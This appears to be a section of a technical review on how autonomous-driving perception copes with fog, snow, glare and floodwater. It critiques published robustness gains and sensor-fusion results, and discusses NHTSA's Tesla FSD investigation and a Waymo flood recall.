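Newer simulators use a generative world model, a network trained on driving video that produces the next camera images from earlier ones and the car's planned movement. The driving system reacts to each new image, which makes the test closed-loop. These models can create weather that test teams rarely encounter. Examples from Waymo (2026) include light snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, a tornado and a flooded street, all with matching LiDAR data. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (Basant, Kar and colleagues, 2026) also lists rare weather among the situations its model can generate for closed-loop tests.

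Frame rate is still a constraint. *ZYT-World* reports four frames per second for seven cameras on two graphics processors. At that rate, a car moving at 50 km/h travels about 3.5 m between frames, so an object that should come into view gradually may appear suddenly.

It is harder to establish whether the generated weather is accurate enough for testing. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes a model that Xiaomi uses for closed-loop tests of its driving software, and reports two common scores, FID for images and FVD for video. Both compare statistical features of generated and real material, so scenes that look typical score well. At a visibility of 50 m, a pedestrian 30 m away should keep about 17 percent of the original contrast. A generated scene that left 40 percent could still look like convincing fog, but the test would be much too easy.

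Other studies judge the generated video by how a driving system responds to it. In *Drive&Gen* (2025), a planner drives on generated video, and its error is the average distance between its path and a reference path. As with other artificial weather, the traffic can stay the same when the conditions change. When the researchers removed the description of road users from the generator's input, the planner's error over five seconds rose from 0.86 to 1.12 m. Removing the description of the weather changed the error by only 0.0001 m.

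That tiny change is not evidence that the generated weather is realistic. The planner may be insensitive to weather, the test scenes may have been mostly clear, or the generated rain and fog may have preserved everything the planner needs. In the last case, the generator would be of little use for finding bad-weather failures, even if its images looked good.

A more direct test would be to drive a car through fog of measured visibility, generate the same road at the same visibility, and compare the distances at which the software detects each object in the real and generated versions. The test would need to include failures, because two sets of safe drives can agree for the reasons seen in *SimFusion*. Waymo's *creating an all weather driver* (2025) describes winter testing on public roads, on closed courses and in simulation, so the company probably has the recordings needed for a similar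 comparison in snow.

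## Trials of methods that make perception more robust

When a test exposes a weakness in bad weather, engineers can retrain the model, clean up its input, add a sensor, or change the confidence threshold for reporting an object. Published gains range from under one point of mAP to more than 30, and much of that range comes from differences in how researchers measured them.

### How to read a reported gain

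In *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, Gohari, Mehr and Eskandarian (2026) fine-tuned a detector on images from drives in difficult weather and light. Its average mAP rose from 34.19 to 50.23 percent. This is an increase of 16.04 percentage points, or 47 percent in relative terms, though they describe it as 16.04 percent higher. Relative increases can make a weak model look better than it is. A detector that improves from finding 2 percent of pedestrians to 4 percent has a relative increase of 100 percent but still misses 96 percent of them.

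The baseline also affects the gain. Gohari and colleagues started with a YOLOv8 detector trained on COCO's everyday photographs, so fine-tuning also taught it their cameras, roads and labelling rules. The largest improvement, 32.73 points, came on residential streets in direct sunlight, not in fog, rain or snow. Without a second detector fine-tuned only on well-lit images from the same cameras, nobody can tell how much of the gain comes from resistance to weather.

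A remedy can also make the model worse in clear weather, just as some defences against attackers do when there is no attack. Mohamed and Huang trained Faster R-CNN on 270,000 images from Waymo's public dataset, once as recorded and once with artificial fog at visibilities from 50 to 300 m. Training on fog raised the mAP in that fog from 0.249 to 0.312, a gain of 0.063, and lowered it in clear weather from 0.335 to 0.308, a loss of 0.027. If f is the share of driving that takes place in fog, the two effects cancel out when

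f · 0.063 = (1 − f) · 0.027

which gives f = 0.3. Judged by average mAP, the fog-trained model would be the better choice only where fog accounts for more than 30 percent of driving. A carmaker might still prefer it if missed objects cause more crashes in fog, or might install both models and switch between them, which requires the car to recognise fog.

The most important check is whether the same software produced the training and test weather. If it did, the model may have learned the software's quirks. Mohamed and Huang also tested their models on 1,140 photographs of real fog, where the gain from training on fog disappeared. The fog-trained model scored 0.059 and the clear-trained model 0.065.

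### A separate model for each fog density

The artificial weather in corruption benchmarks can also be used as training data. In *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling*, Chaar and Weidl (2026) trained one YOLOv12 detector on clear images and four others on different fog densities. They used 8,100 training images and 4,800 test images from Waymo's dataset. To simulate the fog, they estimated the distance to every pixel and applied Koschmieder's law with extinction coefficients from 0.03 to 0.12 per metre. The resulting visibilities are about 100, 50, 33 and 25 m, so even the fog they call light is thick.

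The table gives the detection recall for objects within 100 m.

| Training images | Clear test | 100 m visibility | 50 m | 33 m | 25 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.363 | 0.276 | 0.196 | 0.123 | 0.076 |
| 100 m visibility | 0.346 | 0.337 | 0.304 | 0.265 | 0.225 |
| 50 m | 0.307 | 0.320 | 0.302 | 0.279 | 0.242 |
| 33 m | 0.283 | 0.301 | 0.392 | 0.275 | 0.254 |
| 25 m | 0.224 | 0.256 | 0.257 | 0.243 | 0.232 |

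(The 0.392 is probably a misprint for 0.292, which would fit between its neighbours.)

In the thickest fog, detection recall rose from 0.076 for the detector trained on clear weather to 0.232 for the one trained on that fog. The fog-trained detector found three times as many objects, but it still missed 77 percent of all objects. Many of those were probably small or partly hidden, since the clear-trained detector missed 64 percent even in clear weather. Others had vanished from the image, so no amount of training could help a detector find them. At a visibility of 25 m, an object's contrast falls as e^(−0.12d), and beyond about 46 m even a black object differs from white fog by less than one step on a brightness scale of 255.

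Chaar and Weidl conclude that several specialised models can make perception more robust than one general model, but the table gives only weak support for this. The detector trained at 100 m visibility achieved about 95 percent of the specialised detector's gain in the thickest fog, and it lost 0.017 in clear weather, compared with 0.139 for the specialised detector. The detectors trained at 50 and 33 m both did better at 25 m than the one trained at 25 m. Chaar and Weidl suggest that three models may be enough, one each for clear weather, light fog and moderate fog. A single model trained on mild fog might do nearly as well, and the car would not have to measure the fog to choose a model. For all of these results, the same software made the fog used in training and testing.

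Panwar and colleagues compared training on a mixture of three fog densities with training on a single density, using two 3D detectors and simulated fog. The mixture gave a higher mAP in five of six comparisons, by 0.4 to 2.8 points. The exception was a camera and LiDAR detector in dense fog, which did best after training on dense fog alone. For each test, the researchers reported whichever stage of training scored best on that test, so differences this small are weak evidence.

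### When further training stops helping

More training on artificial weather does not always make a detector more robust. Pettersen and Zhu applied their first-failure score to four versions of a detector that finds cones for an autonomous racing car. The original version was not trained on bad weather and withstood an average strength of 83.9 percent over seven conditions. One round of training on artificial weather raised this average to 89.6 percent. Two further rounds left it slightly lower, though still above the original version's.

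The effects of retraining varied widely between conditions. The first round raised the score in sun flare from 65 to 92.5 percent, but the retrained versions improved by only 2 to 5 points in rain and darkness. In snow, every retrained version did worse than the original, a loss that the average score does not show. The original scored 72.4 percent in snow, and the best retrained version scored 69.7 percent.

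Pettersen and Zhu attribute the results to diminishing returns and to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a network learned earlier. Diminishing returns fit the averages well. Forgetting explains the snow results less convincingly, because the original detector had no snow training to forget and the loss appeared after the first round. The later rounds also added pictures of orange cones and, in the last round, real images of bad weather, so the versions differ in more than the amount of training. The snow software may also be part of the cause, since its effect jumps at the first step.

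### From artificial fog to real fog

In a test by Mohamed and Huang, detectors that trained on artificial fog before real fog did slightly worse than one that skipped the artificial fog. They divided their real fog photographs into training, validation and test sets. A detector trained on the roughly 800 real training images, without any artificial fog, scored 0.255. Detectors that first trained on 270,000 artificially foggy Waymo images scored 0.245 and 0.249 after the same real training.

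The researchers then raised the learning rate tenfold, so that each round of real training changed the network more. The two prepared detectors now scored 0.257 and 0.261. The best score, 0.267, came from a detector prepared on Multifog KITTI, an older set of 7,481 artificially foggy images. The study's headline gain of 0.0117 comes from this result. In a separate experiment, 22 volunteers had judged the new fog more realistic than Multifog KITTI's in 93 percent of comparisons, but it was evidently no better as training material.

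Even the gain of 0.0117 is probably an overestimate. Mohamed and Huang compared the learning rates on the test images, which favours whichever rate happens to suit those images. They left the detector without preparation at the default rate.

An older method shows the same gap between artificial and real fog. DA-Detect (2023) adapts a detector to unlabeled foggy images, and raised mAP from 23.4 to 42.3 percent in artificial fog. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, tested it on photographs of real fog from the DAWN collection, where it scored 20.4 percent against 21.4 for the comparison detector. Artificial corruptions did help the Volkswagen's camera model in real rain, but the car was driving on the same street the model was trained on.

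### Removing the fog, or training on it

Instead of retraining the detector, engineers can put a dehazing program in front of it. The program estimates the brightness of the fog, A, and the share of light that gets through, t, and then reverses Koschmieder's law to recover the clear image:

J = A + (I − A) / t

Dividing by t limits what dehazing can achieve. At a visibility of 50 m, t is about 0.17 for an object 30 m away, so the program multiplies both the faint remaining contrast and the camera's noise by about six.

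Panwar and colleagues compared dehazing with training on fog, using YOLOv8 detectors throughout. Their FogDrive dataset contains 666 scenes from the CARLA simulator, each in clear air and in three densities of fog. They tested two dehazers. The dark channel prior, a 2009 method that needs no training, assumes that every small patch of a haze-free outdoor picture contains something nearly black in at least one colour, so any brightness there must come from haze. DehazeFormer is a neural network. The table gives the mAP at an overlap threshold of 0.5. The detector trained on clear scenes scored 0.692 in clear air.

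| Approach | 165 m visibility | 100 m | 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-trained detector, foggy images | 0.561 | 0.459 | 0.272 |
| Same detector after DehazeFormer | 0.585 | 0.501 | 0.327 |
| Same detector after the dark channel prior | 0.627 | 0.557 | 0.438 |
| Detector trained on fog of that density | 0.693 | 0.716 | 0.647 |

In dense fog, the dark channel prior recovered 40 percent of the lost accuracy and training on fog recovered 89 percent. Training on fog also more than doubled detection recall in dense fog, to 0.591, and improved precision.

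The researchers also fine-tuned DehazeFormer on FogDrive images. Its output then matched the clear originals far more closely than the dark channel prior's did, but the detector performed no better on it. Panwar and colleagues suggest that detectors rely on outlines and contrast, while the usual image-quality scores depend on accurate colour and texture. A team that chose a dehazer by image quality could therefore miss the one that works best for detection.

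The comparison favours training on fog in two ways. The detector given dehazed images had trained only on clear images, never on dehazed ones, while the fog-trained detector had trained on exactly the fog used in the test. At 100 m, the fog-trained detector even scored higher than the clear-trained detector did in clear air. Panwar and colleagues explain that simulated fog at this density hides distracting background but none of the vehicles that count towards the score. Real fog with patches, spray and headlamps would probably help less.

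*A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026), which also used artificial fog, reaches a similar conclusion for drones. Training that included fog was more reliable than dehazing, which helped most when the detector had not yet adapted to fog.

Tests on real fog give dehazing some support. *ADAM-Dehaze* (2025) estimates how dense the haze is and chooses a light, moderate or complex dehazing network to match. It reports gains of up to 13 points of mAP on real foggy images. Those gains are over untreated images, so they do not show that dehazing beats training on fog. A result that Taylor and colleagues cite comes closer to showing this. Image-adaptive YOLO (2022) trains a detector together with a small network that adjusts the image's haze, colour, sharpness and other properties. It scored 37.1 percent on real fog, while the same kind of detector trained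 on the same data without the adjustments scored 30.8 percent. Training the detector and the adjustment network together may therefore work better than either dehazing or training on fog alone.

### Labelling real bad weather automatically

Training on images of real bad weather avoids the problem of artificial fog, but people have to label the images, which took more than three hours per image for ACDC. Gohari and colleagues used SAM3, a large model that finds objects a user names in words, to do the labelling. SAM3 is too slow to run in a car, but it can label recordings afterwards, and a fast detector can then learn from those labels. The recordings covered campus, highway, residential and rural routes in fog, rain, snow and several kinds of light. People labelled only the 750 test images.

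In highway fog, the fine-tuned detector's mAP rose from 16.83 to 45.48 percent. This is one of the largest gains reported in real weather, but it probably overstates what the detector would gain on a new road. The researchers took one frame every half second and excluded only the test frames themselves from the training set, so the detector could have trained on almost the same view of the same car that it was tested on. Each combination of route and condition also had only 30 test images.

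The scoring method may account for part of the gain. Gohari and colleagues discarded every detection with a confidence below 0.5, so a detector that found a car in fog with 0.4 confidence got no credit. If fine-tuning raised that confidence to 0.6, the score would improve even though the detector had found the car both times.

On unlit highways at night, even SAM3 scored only 26.8 percent. Gohari and colleagues conclude that better training cannot overcome the limits of cameras, and that driving safely in such conditions also requires LiDAR or radar.

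### Combining sensors according to their reliability

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors so that one can compensate for another's weaknesses. If a camera misses 40 percent of cars and a LiDAR misses 30 percent, and their misses are independent, both miss only 12 percent. Fog and snow weaken this advantage because they affect both sensors at once. A failed sensor can also do harm if the system keeps relying on it.

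Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, designed a way to reduce the influence of the parts of a camera image that weather has spoiled. They added a camera to L4DR, an existing detector that combines LiDAR and radar. Training works in three steps:

1. The researchers sort the recordings by how much of the camera's view the weather blocks: none, part or all.
2. The system compares what the camera and the LiDAR–radar detector register at the same place in the scene. It learns to give matching places a high similarity score in clear images and a low one in blocked images.
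3. A small network learns to predict these scores from the camera image alone, which gives a reliability R between 0 and 1 for each part of the image.

On the road, the system multiplies the camera's contribution at each point by

weight = 0.2 + 0.8 · R

A clear part of the image (R = 1) keeps its full weight, while a part hidden by snow on the lens (R = 0) keeps 20 percent of its weight.

The researchers tested the system on K-Radar's recordings of real weather. The table gives the average precision, in percent, for detecting saloon cars, with predicted and labelled boxes compared as seen from above.

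| Weather | LiDAR and radar | Camera added without weighting | Camera added with reliability weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 76.8 | 79.8 | 82.0 |
| Overcast | 88.6 | 83.5 | 88.2 |
| Fog | 89.7 | 92.2 | 93.9 |
| Rain | 78.2 | 79.1 | 82.6 |
| Sleet | 59.3 | 59.2 | 63.0 |
| Light snow | 80.9 | 85.7 | 88.5 |
| Heavy snow | 53.8 | 58.4 | 60.4 |

With weighting, the camera improved the result in every condition except overcast weather and did not reduce accuracy in normal weather. The gains were less consistent when Park and colleagues compared full 3D boxes, which also have to match in height. On this measure, the score rose only from 37.0 to 37.8 in heavy snow and fell from 53.8 to 53.3 in rain.

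Weighting helps most clearly when the camera is partly or wholly blocked. In recordings where weather blocked the entire view, adding the camera without weighting lowered the score from 59.0 to 55.6, while adding it with weighting left the score at 59.0. The weighting depended on the reliability labels. When the researchers let the network learn its own weights without them, the overall score fell from 78.6 to 76.4, below that of the system without any weighting.

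Park and colleagues highlight a gain of 6.5 points from adding a camera, but this was with a weaker LiDAR–radar detector, whose score rose from 64.5 to 71.0. L4DR scored 77.5 even without a camera, and adding one raised its score by 4.5 points. The camera also slowed L4DR from 5.4 to 4.2 frames per second on a desktop graphics processor, so a car at 50 km/h would travel 3.3 m between frames instead of 2.6 m. The tests covered only saloons in a strip about 13 m wide, so they left out pedestrians and most crossing traffic.

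*SAMFusion* (2025) combines an ordinary camera, LiDAR and radar with a gated camera, which sends out a flash of near-infrared light and opens its shutter only when light from a chosen distance returns. Much of the light that nearby fog scatters back arrives before the shutter opens, so it does not degrade the image. In real recordings, average precision for pedestrians 50 to 80 m away was 17.2 points higher than with earlier methods in dense fog and 15.6 points higher in heavy snow. When Park and colleagues rebuilt the method for the K-Radar dataset, which has no gated camera images, it scored 56.7 percent for saloons, well below L4DR. The benefit of a fusion method can therefore depend heavily on having the sensors it was designed for.

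Adding radar brought much smaller gains in FogDrive. When Panwar and colleagues added it to a camera and LiDAR detector, mAP rose by 0.8 to 1.3 points, with the smallest gain in the densest fog. The radar faced only forwards and covered 43 percent of the vehicles. The version with radar also had 13 more rounds of training than the version without it, which could account for a gain of this size.

### Weather that was missing from the training data

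A self-driving car will encounter weather that its training data did not include. To test for this, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment*, trained LiDAR–radar detectors on K-Radar's normal weather, rain and sleet, then ran them in fog and snow as well. Their own method, DCDA, is designed to repair the LiDAR data inside the network. It adds a little noise to the internal LiDAR map and removes it in three steps, using the radar as a guide. Training applies one penalty if the repaired map does not resemble a clear-weather map, and another if a detector trained in clear weather cannot find the objects in it.

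Compared with L4DR, DCDA raised average precision from 81.3 to 88.8 percent in fog, from 74.8 to 77.1 in light snow and from 31.7 to 35.9 in heavy snow. With full 3D boxes, the average gain over the unseen conditions was 7.7 points, but about half of that came from overcast weather, which is hardly adverse. Repairing every frame increased processing time from 30 to 71 milliseconds. Skipping the repair when the weather looked normal reduced this to 60.

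The researchers also trained on normal weather and light snow, then tested in heavy snow. DCDA scored 37.9 percent and L4DR scored 30.6 percent, but in normal weather DCDA scored about three points lower.

L4DR's results in the two studies suggest how much real training data help. Park and colleagues, whose training data included all of K-Radar's weather, measured 76.8 percent in normal weather, 89.7 in fog and 53.8 in heavy snow. In the other study, which left fog and snow out of training, the scores were 68.3, 81.3 and 31.7. The gap is about 8 points in normal weather and in fog, and 22 in heavy snow. Both versions had trained on normal weather, so the 8-point gap there probably comes from other differences between the studies. Leaving heavy snow out of the training data may therefore have lowered the heavy-snow score by around 14 points, more than three times what DCDA recovered.

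### Thresholds that limit the share of missed objects

Changing a detector's confidence threshold requires no retraining. A threshold that works in clear weather may reject many real objects in fog, because the detector gives them lower confidence scores. Taylor and colleagues left a YOLOv8 detector unchanged and set a separate threshold for each kind of weather, using a statistical method called conformal risk control.

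The tester first chooses a miss budget α, such as 0.2, and collects n labelled images of one kind of weather. For every possible threshold τ, the tester finds the share of real objects in each image that have no matching detection at or above τ. R(τ) is the average of these shares over the n images. The method then selects the highest threshold for which

(n · R(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 stands for a future image in which the detector misses everything, so the limit holds even in the worst case. With a budget of 0.2, R(τ) may be at most 0.194 with 128 images and 0.16 with only 20. Suppose that in 128 foggy images the detector misses 26 percent of objects at a threshold of 0.3, 21 percent at 0.2 and 18 percent at 0.1. Of these three, the method would select 0.1, the only one that keeps R(τ) below 0.194.

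The guarantee is that in a new image of the same kind, the expected share of missed objects is no more than α. This limit applies to the average, so the detector could miss no objects in one image and 60 percent of them in the next. Like mAP, the guarantee gives near and distant objects the same weight. Most importantly, it assumes that the new image is exchangeable with the calibration images, meaning that it could just as well have been one of them. If the calibration images show light fog and the car drives into dense fog, the guarantee no longer applies.

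On DAWN's real photographs, a single threshold for all weather missed 25.1 percent of objects in fog. With a separate threshold for each condition, the miss rate was between 18.8 and 19.4 percent in fog, rain, snow and sand. But Taylor and colleagues split each set of photographs at random into a calibration half and a test half, which makes the halves exchangeable by design. The result shows that the procedure works as the theory predicts, but it does not show that a threshold calibrated on one foggy road will work on another.

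The separate thresholds produced more false alarms, with 1.6 to 6.2 per image on DAWN. On BDD100K, a threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28 to 36 percent of objects at night. Thresholds calibrated at night brought misses back within the 20 percent limit, but with 43 to 117 false alarms per image. A planner could not brake for all of these, so later stages would have to filter them out and might discard real objects too. Even at the lowest threshold, the detector missed 11 to 18 percent of objects, so no threshold could meet a limit of 10 percent. The method also requires identifying the weather, and the camera-based classifiers that the researchers tried could not reliably identify fog.

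Taylor and colleagues therefore propose letting the carmaker set the price. The carmaker chooses λ, the number of false alarms it would accept to avoid one missed object. A second model estimates the probability p that each detection is real. Keeping the detection costs 1 − p false alarms on average, and dropping it costs λ · p, so the system keeps it when

p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

If λ is 10, the system keeps every detection with at least a 9.1 percent chance of being real. Fog is again the weak point, because 17 percent of DAWN's fog detections near that cut-off were real. The model underestimated that chance, so the system would discard too many of them. The researchers plan to add a guaranteed limit on misses to this rule.

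### The reported gains side by side

The scores below use different measures, objects and datasets, so a larger gain does not mean a better method. AP is average precision, calculated by comparing predicted and labeled boxes as seen from above.

| Method | Sensors | Condition | Test weather | Before and after | Effect in clear weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model for one fog density (Chaar and Weidl) | Camera | Fog, 25 m visibility | Artificial, same software as training | Detection recall 0.076 → 0.232 | 0.363 → 0.224 |
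| Training on mixed fog (Mohamed and Huang) | Camera | Fog, 50–300 m | Artificial, same software as training | mAP 0.249 → 0.312 | 0.335 → 0.308 |
| Same model, other test | Camera | Fog | Real | mAP 0.065 → 0.059 | 0.335 → 0.308 |
| Artificial fog, then real fog (Mohamed and Huang) | Camera | Fog | Real | mAP 0.255 → 0.267 at best | Not part of the comparison |
| One round of weather training (Pettersen and Zhu) | Camera | Seven conditions | Artificial | First-failure score 83.9% → 89.6% | Not part of the score |
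| Dark channel prior (Panwar and colleagues) | Camera | Fog, 50 m | Simulated | mAP 0.272 → 0.438 | Not part of the comparison |
| Training on dense fog (Panwar and colleagues) | Camera | Fog, 50 m | Simulated, same software as training | mAP 0.272 → 0.647 | Not part of the comparison |
| Automatic labels (Gohari and colleagues) | Camera | Average of 24 route and weather or light conditions | Real, same drives as training | mAP 34.2% → 50.2% | Left out of the average |
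| Reliability weighting (Park and colleagues) | Camera added to LiDAR and radar | Heavy snow | Real | AP 53.8% → 60.4% | 76.8% → 82.0% |
| DCDA instead of L4DR (Li, Geng and colleagues) | LiDAR and radar | Heavy snow, after training on light snow | Real | AP 30.6% → 37.9% | 71.6% → 68.4% |
| Radar added (Panwar and colleagues) | Radar added to camera and LiDAR | Fog, 50 m | Simulated | mAP 0.655 → 0.663 | Not part of the comparison |
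| Weather-specific threshold (Taylor and colleagues) | Camera | Fog | Real | Missed objects 25% → 19% | None, if the car identifies the weather correctly |

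## Crashes, investigations and recalls on public roads

Perception tests rarely check whether a car warns its driver in time or how it responds to a hazard it has detected. The US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has acted on both kinds of failure. In one case, Teslas crashed in glare, fog and dust, and in the other, a driverless Waymo car drove into floodwater.

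### Nine Tesla crashes in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes using cameras alone, and the driver must watch the road. On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation after four reports of crashes in which a Tesla with FSD switched on had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), one of the cars hit and killed a pedestrian, and another crash caused an injury. The investigation covered an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles.

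On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* describes this as the agency's highest level of investigation and often the last step before a safety recall. The opening document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. The agency also planned to analyse six more recent incidents that might be related.

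In 2024, NHTSA described the alleged defect as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. By 2026, it had narrowed this to degradation detection, which should recognise when the cameras have become unreliable and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses also revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

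Benchmarks measure how often a model misses a vehicle, but not whether the driver knows that the model has become unreliable. A driver who doesn't know this has little chance of correcting the mistake. ACDC, the collection of real bad-weather images, covers fog, rain, snow and night but has no category for glare or dust, so a good score on it would not rule out crashes like these.

### Why the warning has to come before the obstacle

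A driver who gets an alert needs time to look up, understand the situation and brake. A car travelling at 72 km/h (20 metres per second) needs 80 m to stop if the driver takes two seconds to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. If fog prevents the cameras from detecting a stopped vehicle until it is 40 m away, and that detection triggers the alert, the car reaches the vehicle just as the driver starts to brake.

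The system therefore has to issue the warning when it detects fog, before any obstacle comes into view. Alternatively, it could slow the car. With the same reaction time and braking, a car with 40 m of usable view should travel at no more than about 44 km/h. Glare leaves less time than fog because a car can come over a hill or round a bend and face a low sun within a second.

In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked why, and whether Tesla studied the effect on drivers. Without the chime, unnecessary alerts may annoy fewer people, but a driver looking away from the screen could miss the alert.

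### An update that may have affected three crashes

Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, and added degradation detection through a software update. It reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to degradation detection the next day.

Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. An effect could mean an earlier alert, a slower impact or an avoided crash. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency's concerns cover both the original system and the updated one.

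Tesla has also made a stronger claim about glare. NHTSA's companion document under the same title, which closed the first stage of the investigation, cites an April 2025 earnings call in which Tesla said that a "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the degradation glare causes. If the term means that the software reads raw values from the camera chip instead of a processed picture, the software could recover detail that the processing discards. It might also preserve a little more of the faint contrast in fog. But it could not recover anything from pixels that the sun has already driven to their maximum value.

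### The request for detection distances

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 numbered requests in a letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). In the eighth, the agency asks for the maximum distances at which the system can detect and classify an object in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and how accurately it measures relative speed in each condition. Tesla must state the visibility or fog density for these figures if it knows them. If it has no such measurements, it must supply comparable test data or explain how it expects performance to change.

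Such figures would be more useful than most published robustness scores, because an engineer can compare them directly with a stopping distance. Several other requests are about the steps between detecting poor visibility and avoiding a crash.

| What NHTSA asked for | What the answer could reveal |
|---|---|
| Time from the moment fog or dust comes into view to recognition, alert and handover | Whether a driver had time to react |
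| Number of fog, glare and dust examples in the data used to train and test degradation detection | Whether Tesla prepared the system for these conditions |
| Changes meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and their side effects | Whether fewer false alarms led to more missed hazards |
| Which updates each crashed car had, and when it gave its last alert | Whether the updates could have helped |
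| Monthly mileage since July 2024, by driving mode and car model | Overall crash rates, but not rates in fog or glare |

NHTSA also listed 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asked whether each matches what the system can do. In one, Tesla said FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk replied to a post about FSD's struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight by saying it "can operate in all conditions". A driver who believes these statements has less reason to take over when visibility worsens.

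Tesla's reply was due on 12 August 2026. As of early December, neither a reply nor an NHTSA decision appeared to be public. Tesla may have replied confidentially, since companies can ask NHTSA to withhold business information.

### Tesla's case for cameras alone

Jalopnik quotes two arguments Musk has made for removing radar. He said that once the cameras were good enough, radar reduced the signal-to-noise ratio, so combining the two made the result worse. He also argued that people drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and neural networks should be enough for a general solution.

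Adding a sensor can make perception worse, as a blocked camera did in tests by Park and colleagues. But they eliminated this effect by giving the blocked camera less weight, without removing it from the car.

A second sensor can also help detect when the cameras are degraded. If radar registers a vehicle that the cameras have missed, the cameras may have become unreliable. A system with only cameras has to infer this from the same degraded images it uses for driving.

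The comparison with human drivers is correct but incomplete, because people also crash in fog, and careful drivers slow down. A camera-only car could drive safely in fog if it recognised how much its visibility had fallen and slowed down enough. NHTSA is investigating the ability to recognise reduced visibility.

Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers it particularly relevant to changes in degradation detection and to what Tesla understood about the limits of using cameras alone, and has asked for the related test records and internal messages. The document does not appear to be public, and its title alone does not establish what Tesla's engineers concluded.

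### Nine crashes, but over how many miles?

The nine crashes show that FSD can fail on real roads in conditions that NHTSA describes as relatively common. Calculating a crash rate would also require the number of miles FSD drove in those conditions. Nine crashes would mean one every 1.1 million miles if FSD had covered 10 million miles in glare, fog and dust, but one every 11 million if it had covered 100 million. Tesla could make at least a rough estimate of that mileage, because its cars record where and when they drive, but NHTSA's mileage request does not include a breakdown by weather.

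The number of crashes is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labels prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for parts of the period. The agency's definition of reduced visibility also covers only conditions that the car cannot clear, and it notes that wipers and headlights may clear ordinary rain and darkness. Some crashes in rain or at night may therefore be missing from the count, even though detectors lose much of their accuracy in the dark. On the other hand, glare or fog may be present in a crash without having caused it.

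Tesla's published safety figures combine driving in all weather. According to Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026), cars using FSD travelled 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions, which Tesla defines as those that set off an airbag. Teslas driven manually with active safety features travelled about 2.1 million. Tesla estimates about 699,000 miles for the average US driver, but critics say this comparison mixes different crash definitions and kinds of driving.

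An average like this can hide a serious weakness in fog. Suppose a system has one major collision every 6 million miles in clear conditions and one every 500,000 miles in fog, and that fog accounts for 1 percent of its driving. It would be 12 times as likely to crash per mile in fog, but its overall average would still be one major collision every 5.4 million miles. Drivers may also switch FSD off when visibility gets worse, which would move some of the most dangerous miles into the figures for manual driving.

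Better driver warnings don't help in a car without a driver. Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026 with a small number of Cybercabs, which lack a conventional steering wheel and pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). The agency is examining how Tesla certified them, in an inquiry separate from the one on visibility. When such a car loses its view, the software alone must decide whether to slow down, stop or keep going.

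### A Waymo car that detected floodwater and drove in

On 20 April 2026, an empty driverless Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded section of a 40 mph (64 km/h) road in San Antonio, Texas. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross and continued at reduced speed. WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026) reports that the flood swept the car into Salado Creek and that crews recovered it four days later. Another empty Waymo had needed rescue from high water in the same city on 4 April.

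Four days after the April 20 incident, Waymo's Safety Board decided on a safety recall of 3,791 vehicles with the company's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. Waymo described the defect as a tendency to slow but not stop for a potentially impassable flooded lane on faster roads.

A perception test could have counted the San Antonio encounter as a success, because the car detected the hazard. To stay safe, the car had to detect the water, judge correctly whether it could cross, and choose a safe response. Detection recall measures only the first step. Judging whether the car can cross is difficult because the water hides the road beneath it, so a harmless puddle and a deep flood can look alike.

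The car can make a reasonable choice without knowing the exact depth. It could use the rule that Taylor and colleagues proposed for weighing false alarms against missed objects. If driving into deep water is 50 times as bad as stopping for shallow water, the car should stop whenever the chance of deep water exceeds about 2 percent. It would therefore stop at a chance of 5 percent, even though 19 of every 20 such stops would be unnecessary.

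Unnecessary stops also cause problems. In early May, a Waymo in Austin blocked traffic at a stretch of water that human drivers in the next lane crossed without trouble, according to witnesses cited in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*. On a fast road, a stationary car may also cause a rear-end collision. This risk might explain why the defect concerned faster roads, but the field for the cause in the recall report is empty.

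Slowing down makes sense for a pothole or a shallow puddle because it reduces damage from the impact, but in deep, moving water it only delays the moment when the car loses contact with the road. A useful test would therefore run in a closed loop, measure what the car does at different depths, and count both unnecessary stops and failures to stop. Most artificial rain in image benchmarks leaves the road surface unchanged, so it can't test whether a car would stop for deep water. Waymo's generative simulator can produce flooded streets, so engineers could at least test this in simulation.

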